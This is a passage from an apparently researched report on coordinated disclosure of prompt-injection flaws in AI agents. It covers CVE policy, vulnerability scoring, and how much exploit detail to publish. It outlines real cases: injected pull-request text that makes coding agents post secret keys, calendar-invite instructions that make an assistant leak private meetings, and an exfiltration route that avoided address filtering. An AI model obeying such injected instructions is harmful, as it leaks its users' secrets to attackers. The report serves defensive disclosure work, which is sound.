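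The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a document for a trial scheme for AI companies, gives more specific advice. Participants should not assign an identifier if an attack works only in an installation that the vendor doesn't support, or one without meaningful real-world security relevance. The document suggests asking whether a setup that exposes the flaw to strangers is guaranteed or even likely, and whether the vendor should have left the feature out of the default configuration. These are good questions for any finder to answer in a request. They are easy to answer for a mail assistant, because it is meant to read strangers' email. They are harder for a tool that reads only the user's own notes, because the finder would need to show how a stranger's text realistically gets into them.

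A CVE record can also classify the flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which describes how the attacker influenced the model. If the harness also lacked a permission check, the record should list that weakness too, since it is probably the one the vendor can fix.

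For a time, only the provider of a hosted service could assign or request a CVE identifier for a flaw in it. The CVE Program has since dropped that restriction, and a record now carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every product it lists exists only as a hosted service. In an example from the program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), a Microsoft Word flaw gets the tag only if it affects the online version and not the installed one. For an agent with a harness on the user's laptop and a model on a server, the tag could depend on which part has the flaw.

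The tag indicates that readers may have nothing to install. If the service has no visible version number, the description should give the dates between which it was vulnerable, so that customers can check their logs for that period.

### When a vendor that is a CNA declines

The vendor gets to decide first whether to issue a CVE record, but its refusal isn't final. If it declines, the finder should ask for the reason in writing and respond to it. If the vendor couldn't reproduce the attack, the finder should send better evidence. If it says the behaviour is intended, the finder should show which of the vendor's own security promises the attack breaks.

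If that fails, the finder can ask another CNA whose scope covers the product. VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority* describes one that accepts requests from outsiders but asks them to contact the responsible CNA first and attach any reply. An outside CNA knows less about the vendor's versions, so its record may be less accurate, but it still gives users something to search for. The rules also include a process for vendors to dispute records that others have published.

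The finder can also appeal to the Root, the organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. According to NVD, a higher-level CNA can sanction a member that breaks the rules and require retraining. In September 2026 the CVE board planned a clearer series of steps, from a notice up to possible removal from the Program. However, these measures are for CNAs that break the rules, and a CNA that has considered a report and explained its refusal may not have broken any.

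A finder who doesn't get a CVE ID can still publish on the planned date. The write-up should then serve as the advisory and include the product, the versions or dates tested, the consequences for users, and the precautions they can take.

### "Comment and Control" and the Novee findings

Two sets of findings about coding agents in 2026 had very different outcomes. The security researcher Aonan Guan published the first, which he called "Comment and Control", on 15 April. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he had checked that one pattern of attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent (Guan 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*).

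All three agents work on software projects hosted on GitHub. They read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed code change, and can also access secret keys. Guan's injected text made each agent post keys on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need their own server. The first two agents could start without any action by the victim. Someone had to assign the attacker's request to Copilot, but GitHub doesn't display the part of the request that contained the instructions.

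Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub access tokens. Guan showed that it could, according to ThreatCluster's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical, and paid $100. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation.

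Google paid $1,337. Guan later said in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google's fix added protective instructions to the model's prompt but left the agent with the same tools. He also expected the attack on Anthropic's tool to work again with different text, although he had not tried a full bypass.

GitHub first closed the report, calling it a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from GitHub's code that the product was supposed to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but still called the problem a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

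The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* (Microsoft owns GitHub) reports that none of the three had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory. Novee's findings, which Meged presented that August, did lead to identifiers. Underhill reports that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316. The Gemini CLI flaw received CVE-2026-12537 and the maximum severity score of 10.0.

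| Findings | Product | Vendor's response | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | Claude Code Security Review | Rated it 9.4, blocked one command, added advice to the documentation | None reported |
| Comment and Control | Gemini CLI Action | Added protective instructions to the prompt | None reported |
| Comment and Control | Copilot Agent | Called it a known architectural limitation | None reported |
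| Novee | Claude Code | Issued several patches | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Novee | Gemini CLI | Rated it 10.0 and changed which inputs it trusts | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Novee | Codex | Separated the stages of its own workflow and documented a file as untrusted | None reported |

Neither severity nor vendor explains the difference. Anthropic rated Guan's finding as critical, and both Anthropic and Google appear in both sets. Prompt injection flaws can also get an identifier. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists an earlier GitHub Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in which injected text got the agent to edit a configuration file and then run code.

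The cases differ most clearly in how the vendors described and repaired the flaws. Anthropic and GitHub answered Guan partly by saying that the product was not built to resist such attacks, or that its design had a known limit. With Novee, Anthropic and Google changed specific checks in the harness, so they could describe the old and new behaviour in a record. Google's change also broke some existing setups, so users would have noticed it anyway. This is only a pattern in six cases, and the vendors didn't explain in their published replies to Guan why he got no identifiers. Anthropic's ban on one command was also a specific change to a harness, and it could have supported a record too.

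A CVE identifier doesn't guarantee a clear warning either. Underhill gives one CVE number for the Claude Code findings, although Anthropic patched them in several rounds. If that number covers all of them, a user who installed the first patch could wrongly believe that they were all fixed. Separate records, each listing its own fixed version, would prevent that, which is a good argument for the board's planned "must".

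### Whether a vendor may withhold an identifier

The case for withholding a CVE record is strongest when the vendor has already fixed a hosted product for everyone. Users have nothing to install, and security teams already have many records to deal with. IT Pro reports that more than 67,000 were published in 2026 by mid-September, with 96,000 forecast for the year. Someone at each company has to review every match a scanner reports, so records that require no action take time away from those that do.

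Vendors can also object that a CVE record suits a defect better than a documented limit. If a vendor documents that its agent may follow instructions in any text it reads, a record for that behaviour might list every version as affected and none as fixed, and scanners would report it for as long as anyone used the product. Conversely, if Anthropic had published a record that listed the version with one blocked command as fixed, scanners would have stopped warning users about an attack that Guan expected to work with new wording.

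These arguments are more about how to write the record than whether users need a warning. A record can describe a change as partial and recommend a safer setting. Documentation helps people who are about to install a tool, but those who installed it a year ago have little reason to reread it.

Users who pin a version can stay vulnerable the longest. Pinning a GitHub workflow to one exact version of a tool prevents unexpected updates from changing its behaviour. This is a sensible precaution against malicious releases, but the workflow then keeps running the old version until somebody edits it. The Next Web points out that these users may never learn they are exposed, because their scanners have nothing to report and their security teams have nothing to track.

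An update also doesn't recover stolen keys. Anyone whose agent leaked one needs to cancel it, issue a new one and look for signs of misuse, even if the vendor fixed the product on its own servers months ago. The CVE board noted in September that information about the fix may not be enough if users also need to investigate. Guan advises Copilot users to check whether earlier requests assigned to the agent contained hidden text, which people who hadn't heard of the flaw could not know to do.

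A vendor should publish an identifier, or at least an advisory, whenever users could act on the information, for example by updating, changing a setting or replacing a key. By that test, all three Comment and Control findings deserved a public notice. The case for staying silent is much stronger if a hosted service had a flaw for two hours and complete logs show that nobody exploited it. Even then, a short public note would help other vendors check their own products.

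### How many CVE records concern AI

Flaws without CVE identifiers also distort statistics based on CVE records. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and classed roughly 2,000 (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI.

He sorted the records using several AI agents in an actor-critic design, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. Each record went into one of three groups: no connection with AI, "AI supply chain" or "adversarial AI". The supply-chain group contains traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI systems depend on, and made up about 1.05% of all records (about 1,340). The adversarial group contains attacks on the AI itself, and made up about 0.52% (about 670). The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from the US standards institute NIST. Maugeri found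 that several types were underrepresented, and that records of adversarial flaws had become more common from 2024.

Percentages this small are sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. About 126,000 records had no connection with AI. If the classifier had wrongly put 0.5% of them in the adversarial group, that would be around 630 errors, almost as many as the total number of records in that group. Maugeri recommends using fuller sources, such as the complete text of advisories, and more advanced models.

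The study measures what CNAs recorded, which may differ a lot from what finders discovered. Comment and Control came too late to be included, but its three findings would have added nothing to the count anyway, even though they affected widely used agents. The 0.52% figure is therefore weak evidence that attacks on AI are rare, since it is equally consistent with vendors fixing many vulnerabilities without a CVE record.

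### What CVSS misses in agents

CVSS produces the severity number in most CVE records. Its base score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs, whether a user must take part, and how badly the attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. This score is the same for everyone who runs the affected version.

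The damage from a vulnerability in an agent depends heavily on what the deployer lets the agent do. One company may limit the mail assistant to a single folder and require approval for every message, while another lets it read everything and write to anyone. The base score can't be right for both. CVSS lets each company adjust the score for its own setup, but someone there has to make the adjustment, and they need to know what the agent can access.

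CVSS also has no field for an attack's success rate. It can record that an attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, but a malicious email that works 13 times in 20 and one that works once in 200 could get the same score. The base score also doesn't measure how long an agent acts before anyone checks it, or whether it stores an injected instruction and follows it again later.

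OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover these matters. Version 0.8 starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds a separate score based on ten factors, on the reasoning that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw more severe. The calculation also accounts for the current threat and existing protections, so two companies with the same vulnerable agent can get different scores.

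AIVSS also ranks ten core risks by severity, as judged by experts. Tool misuse ranks first, access control violations second, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions tenth. OWASP says that the categories overlap, and the file leak in the mail assistant could fall under all three. This overlap may help explain why manipulation ranks last even though so many attacks begin with injected instructions. Ranking tool misuse first also fits the findings of Guan and Meged, among others, whose attacks did serious harm because of what the agents could reach.

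The extra detail relies on ordinal scales, which OWASP warns about. The steps on such a scale have an order but no fixed size. A factor rated "high" is worse than one rated "medium", but nobody can say by how much, so adding or multiplying the ratings gives a number that looks more precise than it is. AIVSS seems best suited to a deployer deciding which of its own agents to restrict first. A CVE record has to serve thousands of deployers at once, and a CVSS score with a plain list of the permissions the attack needs is probably more useful to them.

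No scoring system can resolve a disagreement about what a product was supposed to do. Anthropic rated its part of Comment and Control as critical, while GitHub at first told Guan that its part did "not present a significant security risk". The products and their defences differed, so the two ratings needn't have matched. But the companies also disagreed about whether leaking keys in this way was a flaw or a limit of the design, and they would have had to settle that before calculating a score.

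### The pilot for AI companies

AI companies now find flaws in other people's software faster than the existing CNAs were set up to handle. The CVE Program therefore designed the pilot mentioned above, which lets selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover. The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review, after which the Program may continue, change, expand or stop it.

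Participants must follow the ordinary rules and some extra ones. They have to supply reproducible evidence, get a human to validate each finding, check for duplicates and propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer doesn't want one. Every flaw they publish that qualifies for a CVE identifier should get one, however minor. That is a stricter standard than Anthropic, Google and GitHub applied to their own products in April, although a vendor could still argue that a particular behaviour doesn't qualify.

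The extra rules also limit whose products a participant may handle:

- If the product's vendor is itself a CNA, the participant may not assign an identifier.
- If the vendor's policy names another CNA, the participant must try to work with that one first.
- If the vendor is not a CNA, the participant must tell it that it can choose any CNA. The participant may assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

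The 72-hour rule mostly affects small projects. Suppose that at 17:00 on a Friday, a participant writes to the two volunteers who maintain a mail connector. If the period starts with that message, which is the natural reading, it ends at 17:00 on Monday, and the volunteers may have spent most of it away from their computers. Publishing the record at that point would reveal the flaw to attackers, perhaps before either of them had read the report.

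The rule makes sense because it stops an unresponsive project from blocking an identifier indefinitely, but it would be a poor disclosure deadline. The pilot separately requires participants to notify maintainers before publication and to avoid exposing unfixed flaws where they can. They can satisfy both requirements by reserving an identifier after three days and publishing the record on the date in their own disclosure policy. The CVE Program could remove the doubt by applying the 72-hour rule only to assignment.

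Under the first rule, a participant that finds a flaw in an agent whose vendor is a CNA can't assign an identifier itself if the vendor declines to. Like any other finder, it can take the matter to the Root or ask another CNA. The rule prevents competing AI companies from publishing records about each other's products, which seems wise, but the pilot would not have produced identifiers for flaws like Guan's if the vendor was a CNA and refused.

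The Program's document doesn't name the companies that have joined, and neither do the board's minutes for August. Before the pilot, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quoted a suggestion that Anthropic could become a CNA, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic joined the pilot. The minutes for 5 August, published by the CVE Program, describe the pilot as a limited way to bring in organisations that could produce large numbers of findings, with a public issue tracker for feedback.

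Two weeks later the board discussed how the wider community saw the pilot's purpose and terminology. The board asked a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and credit, and to propose changes or confirm that none were needed, according to the CVE Program's minutes. Credit could matter a great deal to independent researchers, who may spend weeks on a flaw that an AI company's system reports the day before they do. The minutes contain no figures on how many identifiers participants have assigned, how many turned out to be duplicates or how often maintainers replied within 72 hours. The final review would need all three figures to show whether the scheme warns users sooner.

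## Deciding how much proof-of-concept material to publish

A disclosure deadline determines when the finder of a flaw publishes, but the finder still has to decide how much to publish. A CVE record needs only a few sentences about the flaw. The finder's own write-up can include much more detail, even the exact email that made an AI assistant send out its files, and anyone who reads that email can try it.

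### Six kinds of material

People often discuss this as a yes-or-no question about "releasing the exploit". In practice, a finder can choose among several kinds of material, which range from a bare notice to a tool that carries out the attack:

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a flaw exists | Users can update, change a setting or switch off a feature | A reason to examine that product |
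| Account of the design that failed | Other vendors can look for the same mistake | Enough for a skilled person to build an attack |
| Recorded demonstration with the input removed | Evidence of the harm that non-specialists can follow | Little more, unless the input is visible somewhere |
| Success rates | A basis for judging urgency and testing a fix | An estimate of how many attempts they need |
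| Working input | A direct test of their own product and settings | An attack they can use at once and adapt |
| Automated tool | Repeated tests on many systems with many wordings | The same ability, against other people's systems |

A finder doesn't have to publish these in order. Someone could release a recording and success rates without explaining how the attack works.

For many conventional flaws, the hardest step is turning a description of the flaw into a working input. With a memory error, this can take a specialist weeks. With prompt injection, it usually takes less work. Once attackers know that a mail assistant sends files to new addresses without user approval, they only need to write an email that gets it to do so, and they can keep rewording the email until it works. Withholding the working input still stops people who wouldn't make that effort.

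A recording of an attack can persuade people who would ignore a written account, such as the manager who decides whether a company keeps using the assistant. But viewers can't tell whether the finder changed the settings or showed the only success in thirty attempts, so the recording should come with the settings and the success rate. The finder should also check every frame before publishing, since the malicious text may be legible in an email preview.

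The working input is most useful to defenders who have to run their own tests. A deployer who has the email can send it to its own assistant and see whether the approval prompt stops the leak. A harmless version, such as the one about penguins, provides part of this benefit. If the assistant mentions penguins, it follows strangers' instructions, though an assistant that passes this test may still obey another wording. Attackers could swap the harmless request for a harmful one, but they would still have to work out how to get the data out.

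Defenders also use published attacks to write detection rules, which search a computer's logs for signs of an attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that derives such rules from public proofs of concept. For 33 of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, Python attack code appeared before the first detection rule in any of three common formats. The median gap was 22 days, so turning the code into rules quickly could have helped defenders about three weeks sooner.

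Matching known attack text works less well against prompt injection, because the injected text may be an ordinary-looking sentence and a rule that matches it will miss a reworded version. A rule that detects a file being sent to a new address works regardless of the email's wording, and defenders can write it from a description of the design alone.

### Bargury's argument for open sharing

The security researcher Michael Bargury argued in April 2025 that finders should share successful prompt injections openly. His essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, objects to vendor programmes that ask for private reports of each one, because they imply that publishing is irresponsible. His argument has five steps:

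1. Nobody can fix prompt injection. When a vendor blocks one prompt, another turns up, often on the same day.
2. Calling a blocked prompt "fixed" gives users false assurance, because an attacker who takes over an agent can still do whatever the agent can do.
3. Vendors choose how much power to give an agent and how much risk to accept, and users have to live with the result. Organisations need vivid examples to judge those choices, and vendors won't hold back risky features without public scrutiny.
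4. Finders should therefore treat a successful prompt like malware. Security teams don't report each new malicious program privately to Microsoft or Apple. They share it publicly so that others can recognise it.
5. Vendors can also take risks by mistake, so disclosure still has a place, but it should concern the agent's architecture instead of a specific prompt.

The first step seems right about models, but a leak requires both a model that follows the attacker's instructions and a way to get the data out. In 2025, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses because earlier attacks had used altered addresses to carry data out. That rule blocked all such attacks, however the attacker worded the prompt. But Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how one of the security company's researchers then got data out without altering any address.

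Bargury's point about false assurance is well supported. Guan expected his attack on Anthropic's tool to work again with different text, and Meged got around several patches in a row. But a finder can correct a false impression without publishing the attack text, by writing that the vendor blocked one wording and that others may still work.

His third step is a good reason to publish something, and a recording would often be enough. People deciding whether to let an assistant read their mail need to see what could happen to them, but they don't need the text that makes it happen.

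The comparison with malware is weaker. As Bargury himself notes, security teams often share the malware's hash, a short string computed from a file. Antivirus software can use the hash to recognise the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. Prompts have no useful equivalent because changing one word changes the hash, so researchers have to share the text itself. Criminals also usually have the malware already when a security team finds it, whereas a new prompt may be known only to the researcher who wrote it. The comparison works much better for prompts that defenders catch in real attacks, and those are worth sharing quickly.

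Bargury could reply that attackers can write their own prompts, so publishing one gives them little. That is persuasive if the prompt shows only that a model follows instructions from strangers, but less so if it took weeks to develop and succeeds nearly every time.

A working prompt may also succeed against products whose vendors don't know about it. Guan's attack pattern worked on coding agents from three companies. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper on more than two dozen flaws in AI coding assistants, found recurring patterns across several vendors' products. Bargury would presumably consider many of these architectural faults and want vendors to hear about them. But a prompt often reveals the fault it exploits. An email instructing an assistant to copy private meetings into a new calendar event also shows readers how the data gets out. Publishing that email while a report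 on the architecture is under embargo effectively ends the embargo.

His position works better if finders distinguish the wording of an attack from the route it uses. If a prompt shows only that a model follows strangers' instructions, a private report achieves little, and the finder can publish the prompt. If the prompt uses a route that a vendor could close, the finder should give the vendor a chance to close it before publishing.

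### Waiting after a patch

After a vendor releases a fix, the finder may still hold back some details while users install it. Anthropic usually waits 30 days before publishing its fullest account, though it aims to share some details as soon as the patch is out. It may shorten the wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress, and may lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy or the software is unusually widespread.

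Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait because attackers can read the patch, and Silvanovich adds that waiting can put users at risk by creating "a false sense of secrecy". Vendors that patch quickly still get some time before publication, since under a 90-day deadline a patch on day 20 normally leaves 70 days, while one on day 89 leaves a single day.

Public source code gives attackers the opportunity that Silvanovich describes. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVE records that linked to a patch on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, developers had committed the fix before the CVE record appeared, and the median gap was 18 days. Anyone following a project's public code during that gap could have read the fix, but they would have had to pick it out from the project's other changes, so these figures don't show how often attackers took the opportunity.

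The argument for waiting to publish is that users are slow to install patches. In *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the security company Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to deploy patches at about 20 days, but the time varies widely by product. According to the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, organisations fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products within 22 days, but take over 900 days to fix half of those in SAP and Linux software. A 30-day wait would therefore cover most fixes to Google and Microsoft products, but only a small part of those to SAP and Linux software.

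Waiting to publish a working input delays attackers who depend on ready-made attacks, but not those who can work out an attack from the patch. Silvanovich's assumption that attackers need no time is prudent for a company planning its defences, but it is a weaker reason for a finder to give a working input to people who could not have produced one.

Her reasoning also applies only when attackers can read the patch. OpenAI fixed the ZombieAgent flaw on its own servers on 16 December 2025 and did not detail how, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Attackers could therefore learn much more from the finder's write-up than if the fix had already been public, so how much detail the finder publishes matters more in such cases.

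The usual reason for waiting to publish doesn't apply when users have nothing to install. The decision then depends on whether the details would help someone attack another product or get around a partial repair. If the finder has confirmed the fix and has good reason to think no other product is affected, waiting another 30 days protects hardly anyone.

### Whether published exploits lead to more attacks

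Withholding a working attack is only useful if attackers would have used it. Researchers have studied whether attackers use published attacks on conventional software, but the effect of publication is hard to separate from the effects of the flaw's own features.

For flaws that let an outsider run code on a machine, the Cyentia Institute found nearly 30 times as much exploitation activity when exploit code was public. Its data covered 13 million active machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. This correlation could arise even if attackers ignored published code, because researchers and attackers may be drawn to the same flaws.

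Suppose that, out of 1,000 flaws, 100 are easy to exploit and affect popular products. Attackers exploit half of these and 1% of the other 900, without looking at any published code. Researchers publish code for 80 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, chosen at random from each group. On average, attackers then exploit about 32% of the flaws with public code (40.45 of 125) and about 2% of those without (18.55 of 875). Publication caused none of this 15-fold difference. In reality, researchers may also publish code because attacks have already made a flaw important.

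Cyentia and Kenna Security also analysed 473 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that criminals got a head start when exploit code came out before a patch. The researchers ruled out several competing explanations, and Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that they found little evidence that publishing code led to earlier detection of attacks or faster repairs. That counts against the claim that publishing an attack speeds up repairs. But since the sample contained only exploited flaws, it can't show whether publication made exploitation more likely.

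The Cyentia Institute also found that detection signatures appeared more slowly after a premature release than after a coordinated one. This is less encouraging than the 22-day gap in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*. That gap shows how early defenders could have used public code, but not whether they did.

In research published in 2015, Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure with coordinated disclosure, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They write in a summary on an LSE blog that attacks began sooner and spread further after full disclosure, but also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. Finders chose which method to use, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways. Earlier publication may also have let the detection systems recognise an attack earlier, which would make attacks seem to start sooner.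 The study doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a working exploit.

Other studies suggest that disclosure brings in new attackers even when some were already exploiting the flaw. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Bilge and Dumitras searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a 2006 finding by Arora and colleagues that releasing a patch also makes attacks more frequent in the short run. That paper describes public exploit code and real attacks as only loosely linked, since many flaws with public code are never used in attacks and many attacks use unpublished code.

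### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures on the time between disclosure and exploitation show a sharp fall, but they depend on which event the researchers count. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) used ENISA's vulnerability database as it stood on 1 July 2026 and found a median of around 550 days for flaws from 2019 to 2021 and 3 to 11 days, depending on severity, for those from 2024 to 2026. The paper also plots data from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the mean fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 3 hours in 2026. That series uses the date an exploit was first published, so it can't show how soon anyone used it.

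Exploitation in recent years also looks faster than it is. A flaw disclosed in June 2026 can appear in a count made on 1 July only if somebody exploited it within a month. Slower cases will enter the data later and raise the average time to exploitation. A fairer comparison would use the share of each year's flaws that attackers exploited within, say, 30 days of disclosure.

Two attacks on frameworks for building AI agents exploited missing security checks in ordinary software, so neither needed a prompt injection. One of the flaws, in Langflow, let outsiders run code without a password. Its advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and within hours Sysdig had set up honeypots, deliberately vulnerable copies that record attacks. The first attempt came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. GitHub had no public proof of concept at the time, but the advisory named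 the vulnerable part of the program and explained how an attacker's code could get in.

Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses, four of which probably belonged to one operator. Some attackers then collected passwords and keys. Withholding a working attack gave users less than a day, because the description of the failed design was enough for attackers to build one. The attack needed only a single web request, so a flaw that was harder to exploit might have given users longer.

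Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that a scanner tested for a flaw in PraisonAI even sooner, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory appeared on 11 May 2026. The scanner confirmed that it could get in without a password but didn't start the agent's work, so this was a search for victims and not yet a full attack. The scanner's author may have had much longer than four hours to prepare if a proof of concept was already public. A record on the vulnerability database site GCVE (2026) shows that CISA assessed the flaw on 8 May, three days before the advisory, and marked its exploitation status as "poc".

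Clark works for Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks and benefits from alarm about fast exploitation. The timestamps are still useful evidence that attackers monitor advisories for agent software, but they don't show how quickly attackers would adopt a published prompt injection. Attackers can scan the internet for exposed copies of Langflow, but to attack by email they have to reach someone who uses the right assistant and then wait for the assistant to read the message.

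Together, these studies give a stronger reason to withhold exploit code before a patch is released than after. The Langflow case shows that when a flaw is easy to exploit, a precise advisory can help attackers almost as much as exploit code.

### Rehberger, Miggo and Radware

Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published a series on flaws in AI agents throughout August 2025. He found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them to the vendors before publishing. Some vendors fixed them within days, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying, according to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). Some flaws were still unfixed when the series began. One of the project's aims is to hold unresponsive vendors to account, according to its website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

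Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 18 of them with videos. Rehberger shares Bargury's belief that the public needs to see these attacks, but he warned vendors privately first. Publishing the posts as a series made it harder for any vendor to dismiss its flaw as an isolated mistake, since readers could see similar problems in competing products. But the posts could also help attackers find the same problems in products he hadn't tested. When a flaw was still unfixed, users needed advice as well as a demonstration. According to its title, his post on the coding agent Cline explains how users can protect their data.

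The security company Miggo waited for Google to address a flaw in its Gemini assistant before publishing its findings in January 2026. An attacker could hide instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, it copied details of private meetings into a new event, which many companies' calendar setups allowed the attacker to read. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* and The Hacker News both report that Google addressed the flaw, but neither gives the date when Miggo reported it or when Google addressed it.

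Miggo published the working input, and TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) reproduces the company's screenshot of it. Showing the text supported Miggo's argument that filters that look for suspicious words are inadequate. In Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), its head of research explains that the instructions were plausible as a request from the user. Readers can judge that claim more easily if they can read the text. But a version that asked for something harmless would have made the same point, and the original could help someone attack another assistant that reads invitations and creates events.

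Radware's report on ZombieAgent has the most complete timeline of the three. Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later. Radware (2026) announced the finding on 8 January, 23 days after the fix. The write-up explains the method step by step and includes examples of the web addresses used, so a capable reader could rebuild the attack.

Because OpenAI did not explain its repair, other vendors could learn a lot from Radware's account. A company that relies on the same rule about altered addresses would discover that the rule isn't enough. Attackers could learn this too, and Radware doesn't mention warning other vendors early. Radware also reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but not the number of trials, so readers can't tell how reliable the attack was.

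All three finders notified the affected vendors privately. Miggo and Radware could most clearly have improved their approach by holding back the most reusable details until vendors of similar products had also had time to check their own products. They would have had to find those vendors and perhaps wait several more weeks, which is a real drawback if many companies make similar assistants.

### Choosing what to release

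The table below starts from the situation on the day the finder plans to publish. It is based on the evidence and arguments above, but nobody has tested whether following it reduces harm.

| Fix | Works on other products | Can users protect themselves? | Known attacks | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None by the deadline | No | Yes, for example by changing a setting | No | Notice with the precaution, account of the design, recording and success rates |
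| None by the deadline | No | No | No | Notice and recording, with only enough explanation to make the risk clear |
| An update that users must install | No | Yes, by updating | No | Everything except the working input and any tool; add the input after about 30 days |
| Confirmed on the vendor's servers | No | They don't need to | No | Everything up to and including the working input |
| Any | Yes | Either | No | Notice for each product when its vendor's time is up; the shared design and input after every vendor has had time to respond |
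| Any | Either | Either | Yes | Notice, precautions and signs of attack immediately; the input only if defenders can't recognise attacks without it |

The last row takes priority over the others. The row on other products comes next, because fixing one product doesn't protect users of the others. Publishing an automated tool always needs its own justification. If only a few vendors or deployers need to test their systems, the finder can give them the tool privately.

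The second row is the most open to objection. Supporters of full disclosure would say that a vague notice puts less pressure on a slow vendor and that nobody can check it. The finder can partly answer this objection by letting a coordinator or independent researcher reproduce the attack and publicly confirm the result. If users can't protect themselves, the finder has to weigh the extra pressure from publishing the full method against giving attackers the means to harm those users.

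On 1 March 2027, a finder reports that an email with injected instructions can make a hosted mail assistant send out files. On 20 March, the vendor changes its servers so that the assistant must ask before writing to a new address, and the finder confirms the change. The same day, the finder discovers that the email also works on a competitor's assistant and reports this to the competitor with a 30-day deadline of 19 April. Nobody has seen an attack.

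The row on other products applies. The finder can publish a notice about the first assistant straight away, so that its users can check their sent mail for files they didn't mean to send. The notice shouldn't explain how the email worked. If the competitor has repaired its product by 19 April, the finder can publish the account of the design and the success rates. A harmless version of the email would then let other companies test their own assistants. It is a better choice than the original because similar products that the finder hasn't tested may still be vulnerable.

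If the competitor has no fix by 19 April but its users can disconnect their files from the assistant, the finder should publish that precaution and the account of the design. The original email can stay private, since users don't need it to disconnect their files.

Two volunteers maintain an open-source connector that companies install on their own servers. A missing check lets anyone on the internet start the connected agent without a password. The volunteers release an update on Monday, and on Wednesday a hosting company sees attackers exploiting the flaw.

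The last row applies, so the finder shouldn't wait for most users to update. The notice should go out on Wednesday with the fixed version, instructions for blocking access from the internet, and advice to replace any keys the agent could use. The finder can also explain the missing check, because the update is public and attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. A conference demonstration that searches the internet for vulnerable connectors should wait. Companies can find most of their own vulnerable copies with a tool that reads the version number without attempting the attack.

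Describing the signs of attack may take more work. With PraisonAI, Clark found that successful requests without a password looked the same as legitimate ones in the application's logs. If the connector has the same problem, the finder should publish the addresses that the hosting company saw and tell companies to check their network records for requests from unfamiliar addresses.

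## Why public lists require a primary source

Once a flaw is public, the editors of vulnerability databases and incident lists decide whether to record it. Security teams consult these lists to see how agents fail in practice, and researchers count the entries to look for trends. Most editors want something a reader can look up, such as a CVE record or a published report. The best support is a primary source, the first record of a fact by someone in a position to know it, such as the vendor's advisory or the finder's write-up. Many lists also accept weaker sources.

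### The lists and what they accept

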